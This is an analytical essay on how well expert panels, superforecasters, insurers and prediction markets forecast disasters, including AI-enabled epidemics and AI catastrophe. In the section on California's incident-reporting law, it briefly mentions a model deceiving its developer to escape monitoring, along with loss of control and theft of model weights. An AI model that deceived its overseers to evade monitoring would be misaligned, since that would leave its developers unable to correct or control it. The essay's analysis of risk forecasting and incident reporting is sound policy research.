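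The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its best methods put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. Comparisons with other forecasters are better evidence of skill, since anyone who answers "no" to every question about a coup will usually be right. The winning methods beat the simple average of a control group, whose members worked alone and without training, by 60%, and beat the other teams by 40%. *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, a government case study, reports a gain of about 70% over its own benchmark.

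Tetlock and colleagues also estimated where the advantage came from. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work together each contributed about 10%. Better statistics contributed another 35%.

Part of the statistical gain came from extremising, which means moving the crowd's average further away from 50%. Each forecaster holds only some of the evidence, so the average tends to be too close to 50%. In the case study's example, 70% might become 90%. The same adjustment multiplies the logarithm of the odds by about 2.6, which would turn a crowd forecast of 2% into roughly 0.004%. Adjusting a forecast of an AI catastrophe this way would be reckless without first checking that the forecasters had independent evidence and that their past 2% forecasts had been too high.

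Several things probably kept the tournaments out of trouble. Members of the winning team staked nothing and earned only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards. Nobody had put a mock assassination contract on a government-funded web page, and Poindexter had left long before. But the lack of serious money can't be the whole explanation, because IARPA later paid cash for accuracy. *And the GF Challenge 2 winners are* (Maliaka, 2020) announced that the winner of one nine-month contest would receive $69,923.

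That prize depended on 304 questions, so one question could change a forecaster's average by at most a 304th of the scoring range. A forecaster might do slightly better because a coup happened, but this gives them little reason to hope for a coup and even less to start one. The public site Good Judgment Open has since run a scored question on domestic terrorism in the United States, a subject that most Americans told pollsters they opposed betting on.

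### Forecasts that few officials used

The agencies also ran their own market, the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, on a classified network from 2010 to 2020. It used points instead of dollars to avoid conflicts of interest. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts on it. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) describes these forecasts as more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports.

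*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) disputes that comparison. Analysts chose whether to take part, so the market may have attracted the best forecasters. Analysts may also be more cautious in official reports, because they have to answer for what they write.

The forecasts had almost no effect, whether or not they were accurate. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 officials and analysts. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market while it ran, and none knew of any attempt to use forecasts from ACE's polls in a finished report.

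When the researchers asked what would make such programmes last, 60% of the interviewees brought up bureaucratic politics. One suspected middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. Another 56% mentioned a lack of interest among decision-makers. One of them said most high-stakes choices do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Nearly half thought officials didn't know how accurate the forecasts were, and an analyst who had ignored the forecasts assumed the participants were colleagues "who were bored". Only 8% blamed the difficulty of using the platforms.

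Most of the interviewees had some connection with forecasting projects, so they may be friendlier to the idea than their colleagues. Even so, their answers raise a problem for the fourth view. A probability produced inside an agency is useful only if somebody senior asks for it, as many interviewees said, whereas anyone can look up a price on Polymarket. 60% of interviewees wanted to require analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it.

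### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, applies these methods to AI and publishes the results. For a 2025 study, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, it questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, deliberately or by accident. They then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about AI:

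| Assumption | Median expert forecast for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block misuse and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen orders | 0.4% |

The last two rows are the most useful to an official because they give a rough estimate of how much the safeguards would reduce the risk. The difference between them, 0.85 percentage points, is nearly three times the original risk.

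*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers by a different method. It starts from tests of what AI systems can do and estimates that AI might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work arrived at similar median estimates, with high uncertainty.

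Most of the institute's experts expected AI to pass the virology test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. By the experts' own estimates, this meant the risk had risen fivefold.

A laboratory trial then surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

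| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists did worst despite knowing the most about laboratory work, though there were only 17 of them and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When the forecasters learned the results, their median forecast for a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

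Their starting figure of 0.3% is odd because it equals the earlier panel's baseline, even though AI had by then passed the test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different definitions, so the figures don't clearly contradict each other. But they suggest that a forecast of the risk if AI can do something may not match what forecasters believe once AI can do it.

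### The continuing panel on AI

The institute's larger project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of an initial 339 computer scientists, economists and other specialists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The panel is due to run for three years, so its members will build up track records on short-term questions.

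In the survey of May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance by 2050 to an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The experts gave it 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that respondents most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from military systems. For a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' medians depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

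| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists argued that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

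The panel's forecasts for smaller disasters conflict with those on Metaculus. The experts gave a 62% chance of the 50-death event and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031. Together these imply about a 15% chance by 2031. In early 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that an AI malfunction would kill 1,000 people or do $200 billion in damage before 2032. That event should be less likely, because it requires twenty times as many deaths or twice the damage and excludes deliberate misuse. Opinions may have shifted in the year or so between the two forecasts, but the higher forecast for what should be the less likely event suggests that at least one of the groups is wrong.

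The Metaculus community was also more pessimistic about catastrophes in general. It gave a 33% chance that the world's population would fall by at least 10% within a five-year period this century, and a 40% chance that AI would be the main cause if it did. Together, these imply about a 13% chance of an AI-caused fall of that size, not far above LEAP's 10% for rapid progress. But the middle half of forecasts about AI's role ranged from 15% to 75%.

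Panels, like exchanges, have to word their questions carefully. LEAP's question about government restrictions on AI covers only a system's initial release. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. Nobody had much reason to dispute this, since no money was lost.

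The Forecasting Research Institute misreported the answers to a differently worded question, which asked panellists to predict what other panellists would conclude about AI progress. Its launch report presented the answers as if they were ordinary probabilities. Outside readers noticed, and the institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

### What forecasters got wrong in 2022

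The longest record for forecasts of AI catastrophe comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. It brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters to answer 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and to try to persuade one another. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential* sets out the results. On AI, these are the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened:

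| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups badly underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. But over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public, so the AI results don't show that superforecasters are poor forecasters in general. Both groups were too optimistic about clean technology. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it turned out to be.

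More worryingly, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat the trend rule. There is limited reason to trust a panel's forecasts of extinction if it can't do better than extending the trend on questions whose answers can be checked.

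The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to believe, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. So the errors about AI progress do not show that the most worried participants were right about extinction, although the people who expected slow progress now have one less reason not to worry.

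### Grading forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasters cannot expect to be scored on questions about 2100, or about what would have happened under a different policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose instead that the organiser divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to research the question properly, the best way to predict their answer is to research it too.

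Forecasters could do equally well without careful work. In Karger and colleagues' example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all answer zero without any research, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all build a careful model and answer 500 million. Each outcome is stable because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can expect to win only by giving the careful answer. The method therefore depends on recruiting people known for their effort.

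Karger and colleagues also model a forecaster who cares somewhat about the truth as well as about the prize. Let *a* be the weight on the truth and *b* the weight on matching the others. The best answer is then:

(*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected answer of the others) ÷ (*a* + *b*)

If everyone has equally good, unbiased evidence, a forecaster expects the others to reach roughly her own estimate, so she reports it honestly. But if she thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, expects the others to say 2%, and cares three times as much about matching them as about being accurate, she will report (20 + 3 × 2) ÷ 4, or 6.5%.

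Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement with other forecasters, so it cannot correct a mistake that they all share. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the mathematics gold medal. If one of them had privately said 50%, that person's Brier score would eventually have been 0.25, much better than the others' score of about 0.95. Reciprocal scoring would have penalised the same forecast for being far from the group.

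It also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues reply that if each member of a team of 50 has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. That argument works for an untranslated article but not for a security breach that only a few people inside an AI company know about.

In the main experiment, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten things that would be known within a month, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. The researchers told some people that their forecasts would be judged by the Brier score, some that their forecasts would be judged by reciprocal scoring, and the rest that accuracy didn't matter. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal scoring group and −0.34 for the third group. On a second measure,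 which used each person's full range of forecasts, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier score.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls the results very promising but notes that the test differed from the method. Participants tried to match a panel of superforecasters rather than a second group like their own. This gave them a good target, which an organiser lacks when nobody knows who is good at forecasting extinction.

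In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 policies or packages of policies. Karger and colleagues think the ranking holds up with hindsight. But nobody can observe what the untried policies would have done, so the study demonstrates how to run the method more than it tests whether the method works. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock still recommend the method for existential risks in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that even modest improvements, limited to the next one to five years, would be very valuable because so many lives are at stake.

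### Records of AI incidents

Forecasters do better when they can start from how often something has happened before. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor supply some of this history, but both rely mainly on news reports, so they leave out undisclosed near-misses. Nobody knows how many near-misses there are for each reported accident.

New laws require developers to report some of these cases. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours.

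Under California's definition, theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a thief could quietly copy a model's weights and the theft might never appear in the state's figures. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

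The European Union's AI Act covers more. Since August 2025, it has required companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying voluntary code of practice gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten days to report a death. A wider reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, depends on rules that will not apply until December 2027.

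Neither system gives forecasters much usable information yet. The European reports go to regulators. California exempts its reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. Those totals could settle questions about the number of incidents, but not about a particular laboratory. A company could not influence the totals as easily as it can influence newspaper coverage.

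### Premiums and bonds as forecasts

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so it has a stronger reason to be accurate than someone answering a survey. Its customers are also insuring against losses they could actually suffer, so insurance avoids most of the moral objections to betting. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 a start-up called Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, against claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected, for example when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

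An insurer can offer such a policy because it can test the chatbot beforehand. Many insurers have been less willing to cover open-ended claims. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted wording to exclude almost any use of AI from several kinds of liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

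These exclusions may reflect how closely the losses are linked, or insurers' ignorance of the risk, as much as how probable the losses are. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. The expected cost is $100 million. If the claims are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $70 million and $130 million. If instead all the customers use the same AI model and any failure hits them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same, but a $10 billion loss could bankrupt the insurer.

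Insurance policies also cap what they pay, so the premium for up to $10 million of cover depends on the chance of claims up to that amount and hardly at all on whether the damage might reach $100 billion. No premium would be informative about a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because the insurer would be unlikely to survive to pay.

Insurers sometimes issue catastrophe bonds to cover losses too large for one company. Investors put up money and receive interest plus an extra payment for the risk. If a specified hurricane or earthquake strikes, they lose some or all of their money to the insurer. In Inbar and colleagues' study, people barely blamed a man who bet against an earthquake, and these investors are in much the same position.

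The extra payment gives an upper estimate of the risk. If investors demand six percentage points a year above a safe return on a bond they would lose completely in a disaster, they probably think the yearly chance is below 6%, because they want some reward for taking the risk. It is hard to say how far below. Investors in an AI bond would lack the century of storm records and detailed models of wind damage that hurricane bond investors can rely on, and they might demand a high return simply because they didn't know how likely a disaster was.

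In 2017 the World Bank tried something similar for epidemics, issuing $320 million of pandemic bonds and $105 million of related derivatives to raise money quickly for poor countries. The $225 million class of bonds paid investors 6.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate, and the riskier $95 million class paid 11.1 points above it. These premiums came to about $25 million a year, and donor governments paid much of it.

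An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid out nothing because their terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, argued that the scheme served investors better than it served people at risk, and that donors would have done more good by spending the money on detecting outbreaks early. For COVID-19, the terms required a twelve-week wait and a test of how fast cases were growing. The scheme paid out about $196 million in April 2020, after the virus had spread around the world, and the World Bank did not renew it.

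Critics objected mainly that the bonds paid out too late, not that investors had profited from death, since investors lost money when enough people died. The precise conditions made it possible to price the bonds but left out a disaster that the public thought they covered. The same could easily happen with a bond for AI disasters, which might require investigators to attribute a blackout to a particular system before anyone received help.

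### Who answers, and how far apart they are

Hanson would object that scores are a weak reward. In the main test of reciprocal scoring, 428 people were offered five $100 prizes, an average of about $1.17 each, on top of a $5 fee. They still tried harder than the group with no reason to be accurate, and the best volunteers for the Good Judgment Project spent dozens of hours a week on forecasts. Enjoyment and reputation can therefore produce a lot of effort, but they seem less likely to persuade an engineer to risk losing a job by revealing a dangerous test result.

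If only the top few forecasters win prizes, someone in the middle of the ranking may have a better chance of winning by exaggerating than by reporting an honest 10%, because the honest forecast will not score high enough to win.

The panels are also small, and their members choose to join. Four of the five ACE teams had difficulty recruiting and keeping enough people, although forecasting took only about an hour a week. Experts who agree to spend weeks on the risk of extinction may already take it more seriously than colleagues who decline. Superforecasters are chosen because they did well on questions about the next year or so, where predicting little change is usually right.

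This may help explain why the groups are so far apart on extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the median domain expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. A later project asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out together why they disagreed. The worried group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

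Combining such forecasts does not settle the disagreement. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. The geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for very small probabilities, is about 1.5%. A government that treated 10% as the experts' view might stop a training run that it would allow at 1.5%, and the difference would come entirely from the choice of formula. Publishing the two groups' forecasts separately, with their reasons, would be more honest, though officials would then have to decide whom to believe.

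## How well prices forecast disasters, and whether they could forecast an AI catastrophe

A worried panel and a sceptical panel can publish forecasts that differ by a factor of a hundred, but a market in which both groups trade produces a single price. That price helps officials only if it is accurate. Prediction markets earned their reputation on elections, where many people trade and can draw on polls. Researchers have only recently had enough contracts on epidemics, storms and wars to test how accurately prices forecast disasters.

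### Influenza, measles and Covid

The most direct test is *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026), which examined 16 weekly Polymarket markets on flu hospitalisations in the United States. The markets settled between January and May 2026. Traders bought contracts on ranges of the season's cumulative hospitalisation rate, so the prices gave a probability for each range. The paper compared these probabilities with forecasts from FluSight, a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention project that combines research teams' weekly forecasts into an "ensemble".

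The market ranked at about the 17th percentile of FluSight's entries, so roughly five in six did better. The ensemble beat it on every measure. A poor forecast can still be useful if its mistakes differ from those of other forecasts, so Dudley and Magdaleno also mixed the market's probabilities with the ensemble's in different proportions. On two of three measures, the best mixture gave the market no weight. On the third, a weight of 18% improved the score from 1.885 to 1.873, which could easily be chance. They chose these weights after seeing the outcomes, which should have made the market look more useful than it was.

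Measles has no equivalent of FluSight, so the measles comparison used ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extrapolates from past case counts. ARIMA beat the market in every month from January to April 2026, with logarithmic scores about 34.4% better. Traders could see the same counts, read the news and run the same model.

Some prices were plainly wrong. A cumulative count cannot fall, yet traders in the first flu market put a 7.84% probability on values below the one already reported. That probability fell to about 1% within a few weeks but never reached zero. Anyone could have made a safe profit by betting against the impossible values, but perhaps it was too small to be worth the effort. An average week attracted $15,000 to $25,000 of trading, compared with about $3.7 billion on the 2024 presidential election.

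Dudley and Magdaleno conclude that public-health forecasters should not use these prices in their current form. Better prices would probably require more money and more epidemiologists in the market, which would mean health agencies encouraging gambling on the illnesses they are trying to prevent. They do not object to this in principle, but find it hard to justify when better forecasts already exist.

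The study covers only one platform and two diseases, with less than a year of data for flu. The researchers averaged each market's score over its whole life, which they say favours the market because late prices reflect newer information. The average also includes early prices, so the advantage depends on when each market opened. The study is good evidence against relying on thinly traded disease markets, but it cannot show how a heavily traded one would perform.

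From July 2021, Kalshi listed weekly questions on Covid cases and vaccinations, which is roughly what academic supporters of prediction markets had recommended. The markets averaged about $8,000 of trading each, according to Asterisk, and no hospital system or disease agency seems to have adopted the prices. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that Germany would report more than 35,000 cases for the week ending 28 December 2021, and it did. One miss proves little, but Asterisk says there were several big ones.

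Heavy trading doesn't guarantee expertise. People traded heavily on Polymarket's hantavirus contract, but infectious-disease specialists thought throughout that a pandemic was very unlikely. The epidemiologist Bill Hanage told Scientific American that such bets "tell you something about how the public feels".

### Hurricanes

Traders do much better at forecasting the weather. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, studied five years of Kalshi contracts on seven American cities. Within an hour of the start of trading, the market's error was about 10% smaller than the best single public forecast's. These traders learn the next day whether they were right and can try again with a new contract, so they get far more practice than anyone gets at forecasting AI disasters.

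Hurricane seasons are a closer comparison. *Can expert prediction markets forecast climate-related risks?* (2024) reviews 24 markets on British weather, wheat yields, El Niño and Atlantic hurricanes, run two to twelve months ahead. The organisers invited people with relevant expertise, who traded for free and could win cash for good performance. An automated market maker let them trade even when few others were active. Events happened about as often as the prices implied, allowing for the small sample. *A market mechanism for synthesizing predictions of physical climate risks* (Roulston and Kaivanto, 2026) reports similar results for horizons of up to 18 months.

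*Tracking evolving views of the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season* (Roulston, Kaivanto and Toumi, 2025) describes one of these markets, which covered the number of hurricanes in 2024. Most forecasters expected an exceptionally active season, but a long lull in late August and early September gave them reason to doubt this before storms returned. According to Asterisk, the market's forecast was more accurate than those produced by other methods. The experts risked none of their own money, so this success supports forecasting by invited experts more than open betting.

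*ForecastEx Odds of a Major Hurricane Landfall Compared to Weather Models* (Brown, 2025) looks at one destructive storm, Hurricane Melissa, which hit Cuba on 29 October 2025. It reports that from the afternoon of 26 October, the odds on ForecastEx, an exchange owned by the brokerage Interactive Brokers, were better than Google DeepMind's weather model at indicating a major hurricane landfall in Cuba. Brown works for Interactive Brokers. The comparison also covers only one storm, so a forecaster who gave every storm high odds would have done well too.

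### Wars and ceasefires

Polymarket has advertised an accuracy of 90.4% one month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50 cents. But 74% of its settled yes-or-no markets ended in No, so someone who always answered No would be right 74% of the time without giving any warning of a disaster.

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) measured how much warning prices gave of events that happened. They identified 208 unscheduled geopolitical events on Polymarket and searched for the first news report of each. A day before that report, the most heavily traded contract stood at 50 cents or more for 56% of the events that had an open contract. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, the figure was 100%.

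| Event | Number | Median price one day before |
|---|---|---|
| Talks, meetings and calls | 61 | 97 cents |
| Sanctions and diplomatic measures | 18 | 76 cents |
| Military strikes | 49 | 32 cents |
| Ceasefires | 22 | 32 cents |

These prices may have been right. Generals try to surprise the enemy, and if a strike has a 32% chance of coming by the deadline, 32 cents is the correct price. Fan and colleagues selected events that happened, so they measured how much notice the prices would have given a reader, not whether the odds were fair. A day before an air strike, a reader would usually have seen a price that made it look unlikely.

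Part of the difficulty is forecasting when an event will happen. A week before the US strike on Iran of 28 February 2026, a contract on a strike by that day cost 20 cents, while one on a strike by 31 December cost 75. Traders therefore thought that a strike, if it came by the end of the year, had about a 27% chance (20 ÷ 75) of coming within the week. A day before the strike, the 28 February contract had fallen to 7 cents. In mid-January, a contract on a strike by the end of that month had reached 78 cents, but no strike came by then. Across all the conflicts in the study, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when an event would happen.

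Prices still give some warning. Suppose a price of 50 cents or more, on the first contract whose deadline is at least a week away, counts as an alarm for the next seven days. These alarms caught 43.5% of events. An event followed within a week for 24.1% of the alarms, compared with 3.9% of all the days studied. Combining prices from contracts with different deadlines raised the share of correct alarms to 44.5%, but lowered the share of events caught to 18.8%. A shipping insurer could use an alarm that is right a quarter of the time, but a city could hardly evacuate four times for each attack.

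It is unclear whether more trading would help much. Fan and colleagues found no sign that heavily traded contracts gave earlier warning. In Asterisk's analysis of 5,703 settled markets on useful subjects, higher trading volume went with greater accuracy in markets lasting at least 90 days, but there was no significant relationship in shorter ones. Asterisk also points out that a story usually attracts traders only once it is big, so these markets are better at monitoring known dangers than at detecting new ones.

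### Does real money make the forecasts better?

The case for open betting on disasters is much weaker if real-money markets don't forecast better than play money or scored forecasts, which avoid most of the objections. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes the best experiment comparing markets with scored forecasts. Over two seasons of a geopolitical forecasting tournament, the researchers randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in a market or to state probabilities. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But the combined forecasts of teams that stated probabilities beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage was largest early in questions that stayed open for a long time, which are the most like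 questions about a distant catastrophe.

Evidence is mixed on whether betting real money makes forecasts more accurate. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites earlier work in which play money did about as well as real money on sport, but real money improved accuracy for other events. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) compares Hypermind, a play-money site with small prizes, with two real-money sites by Brier score, where lower is better. After adjusting for subject, Hypermind scored 0.119, Kalshi 0.151 and Polymarket 0.155. The report comes from Hypermind, and the sites were forecasting different events over different periods, so it concludes only that their accuracy is in the same range.

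Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares forecasts of the same events. On 25 central-bank meetings, superforecasters averaged 0.102 and Polymarket 0.126. Karvetski works for Good Judgment, the superforecasters' company, and interest-rate decisions are very different from wars or epidemics. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on disasters, so defenders of real-money disaster markets cannot yet claim that using real money makes forecasts more accurate.

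### Why a wrong price can last for years

Most of these contracts settled within months. A contract on an AI catastrophe might run for decades and trade at a few cents, and both the long wait and the low price cause problems.

Low-priced contracts are often overpriced. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examines more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and finds that low-priced ones won far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that purchases below 10 cents on Polymarket lost 19.3 cents per dollar. The loss shrinks to 6.3 cents if each contract counts equally, and becomes a gain of 4.1 cents if related contracts are first grouped by event. So a price of 5 cents may well be too high, but it is hard to say by how much.

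The length of the contract matters more. Suppose a contract on an AI disaster runs for ten years, the true probability is 5%, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in ten years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04¹⁰, or about 67.6 cents, today. The most that well-informed traders will pay is:

- for Yes, 5% of 67.6 cents, or about 3.4 cents,
- for No, 95% of 67.6 cents, or about 64 cents.

No costs 64 cents or less only if Yes costs at least 36 cents. When Yes costs between about 3.4 and 36 cents, a trader who knows the true probability would do better to keep the money elsewhere. For example, if excited buyers push Yes to 20 cents, someone who buys No at 80 cents expects to make only about 1.7% a year.

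The width of this gap is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵀ for an interest rate *r* and a term of *T* years, regardless of the probability. It is about 4 cents for one year and 32 cents for ten. A sceptic might buy No hoping to sell it early at a higher price, but that depends on other traders changing their minds. Page and Clemen (2013), who first built this effect into a model of prediction-market prices, showed that traders whose beliefs are close to the price stay out when their money earns no interest.

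An exchange can narrow the gap by paying interest on what traders hold. Kalshi pays 3.5% a year on open positions as well as cash. If the price stayed constant and traders reinvested the interest at 4%, the uncorrected range in the example would shrink from 3.4–36 cents to roughly 4.7–10.4 cents. Interest equal to what traders could earn elsewhere would close the gap. But Kalshi can change its rate at any time, so traders can't count on it for a decade. It also pays interest on a position's current market value, so traders earn less when the market disagrees with them. Polymarket has offered 4% "to keep long-term pricing accurate", but only on a short list of contracts about elections, national leaders and a ceasefire in Ukraine, and none about AI.

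If few people trade, a price of 10 cents is little help in telling whether the risk is 5% or 10%, even with an ideal rate of interest.

### Bets on extinction

If AI kills everyone, nobody can collect on a bet that it would. A Yes contract on extinction is therefore worthless to a buyer who expects extinction, however likely it is, and only No contracts can ever pay out. Even so, if the market pays no interest on the money staked, buyers would refuse to pay more than about 68 cents for a ten-year No contract that pays $1, because they could earn interest elsewhere. The price of Yes could therefore stay anywhere from zero to 32 cents.

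*Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) cites locked-up money as the cause of a Manifold price that once implied a 30% chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030. Manifold's users may also have been unusually worried about AI. In early 2025, two similar questions on the site stood at 13% and 5%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who thinks extinction very likely, created the one at 13%, which was due to close before the date it asked about. Traders could profit from price changes before it closed, so they were forecasting one another's opinions as much as extinction.

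Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan found a different workaround in 2017, in which the optimist pays first. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had the $100 to spend before the world ends.

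This is a loan that the borrower repays only if humanity survives. Leaving aside default, the pessimist gains on average if the probability of extinction exceeds

1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ ÷ *m*,

where *m* is the multiple repaid after inflation and *r* is the interest rate after inflation. With *m* at 2, a rate of 2% and thirteen years, the threshold is about 35%. At 5.5% it is roughly zero, because $100 would double anyway. Caplan accordingly describes the bet as mainly a wager that real interest rates stay below 5.5%. Somebody who could only borrow at a higher rate might accept Yudkowsky's side without fearing AI at all.

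In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports a shorter and more revealing bet. He paid Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. Over about four years at a 2% real interest rate, Colbourn gains on average only if the chance of extinction is above 46%, or if he has an unusually good use for the money now. Caplan adds that people who expect the end should be borrowing heavily, and says he has never met one who claims to be. Some may not borrow because they value a future in which they survive and keep their savings, and few lenders would give them much.

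The optimist must also trust the pessimist to repay the money. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn offers to bet up to $250,000 and says he could sell a rental house to repay it. An exchange normally removes the risk of non-payment by holding both sides' money until settlement. But if it held the pessimist's repayment, the pessimist would have no extra money to spend before the predicted catastrophe, and so no reason to bet. These private bets show that two people disagree, but they can't produce a market price for extinction.

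Most traders could still collect on a bet about a disaster that left most people alive, provided the exchange survived too. But they might value a dollar differently after a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity. If so, the price would reflect that difference as well as the probability of the catastrophe.

### When a warning prevents the disaster

A public price can change the outcome it forecasts. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) calls this effect self-defeating when people's response to the price makes the event less likely. The Policy Analysis Market faced a version of this problem, because if officials responded suddenly when the price reached a fixed level, the market could be left without a stable price.

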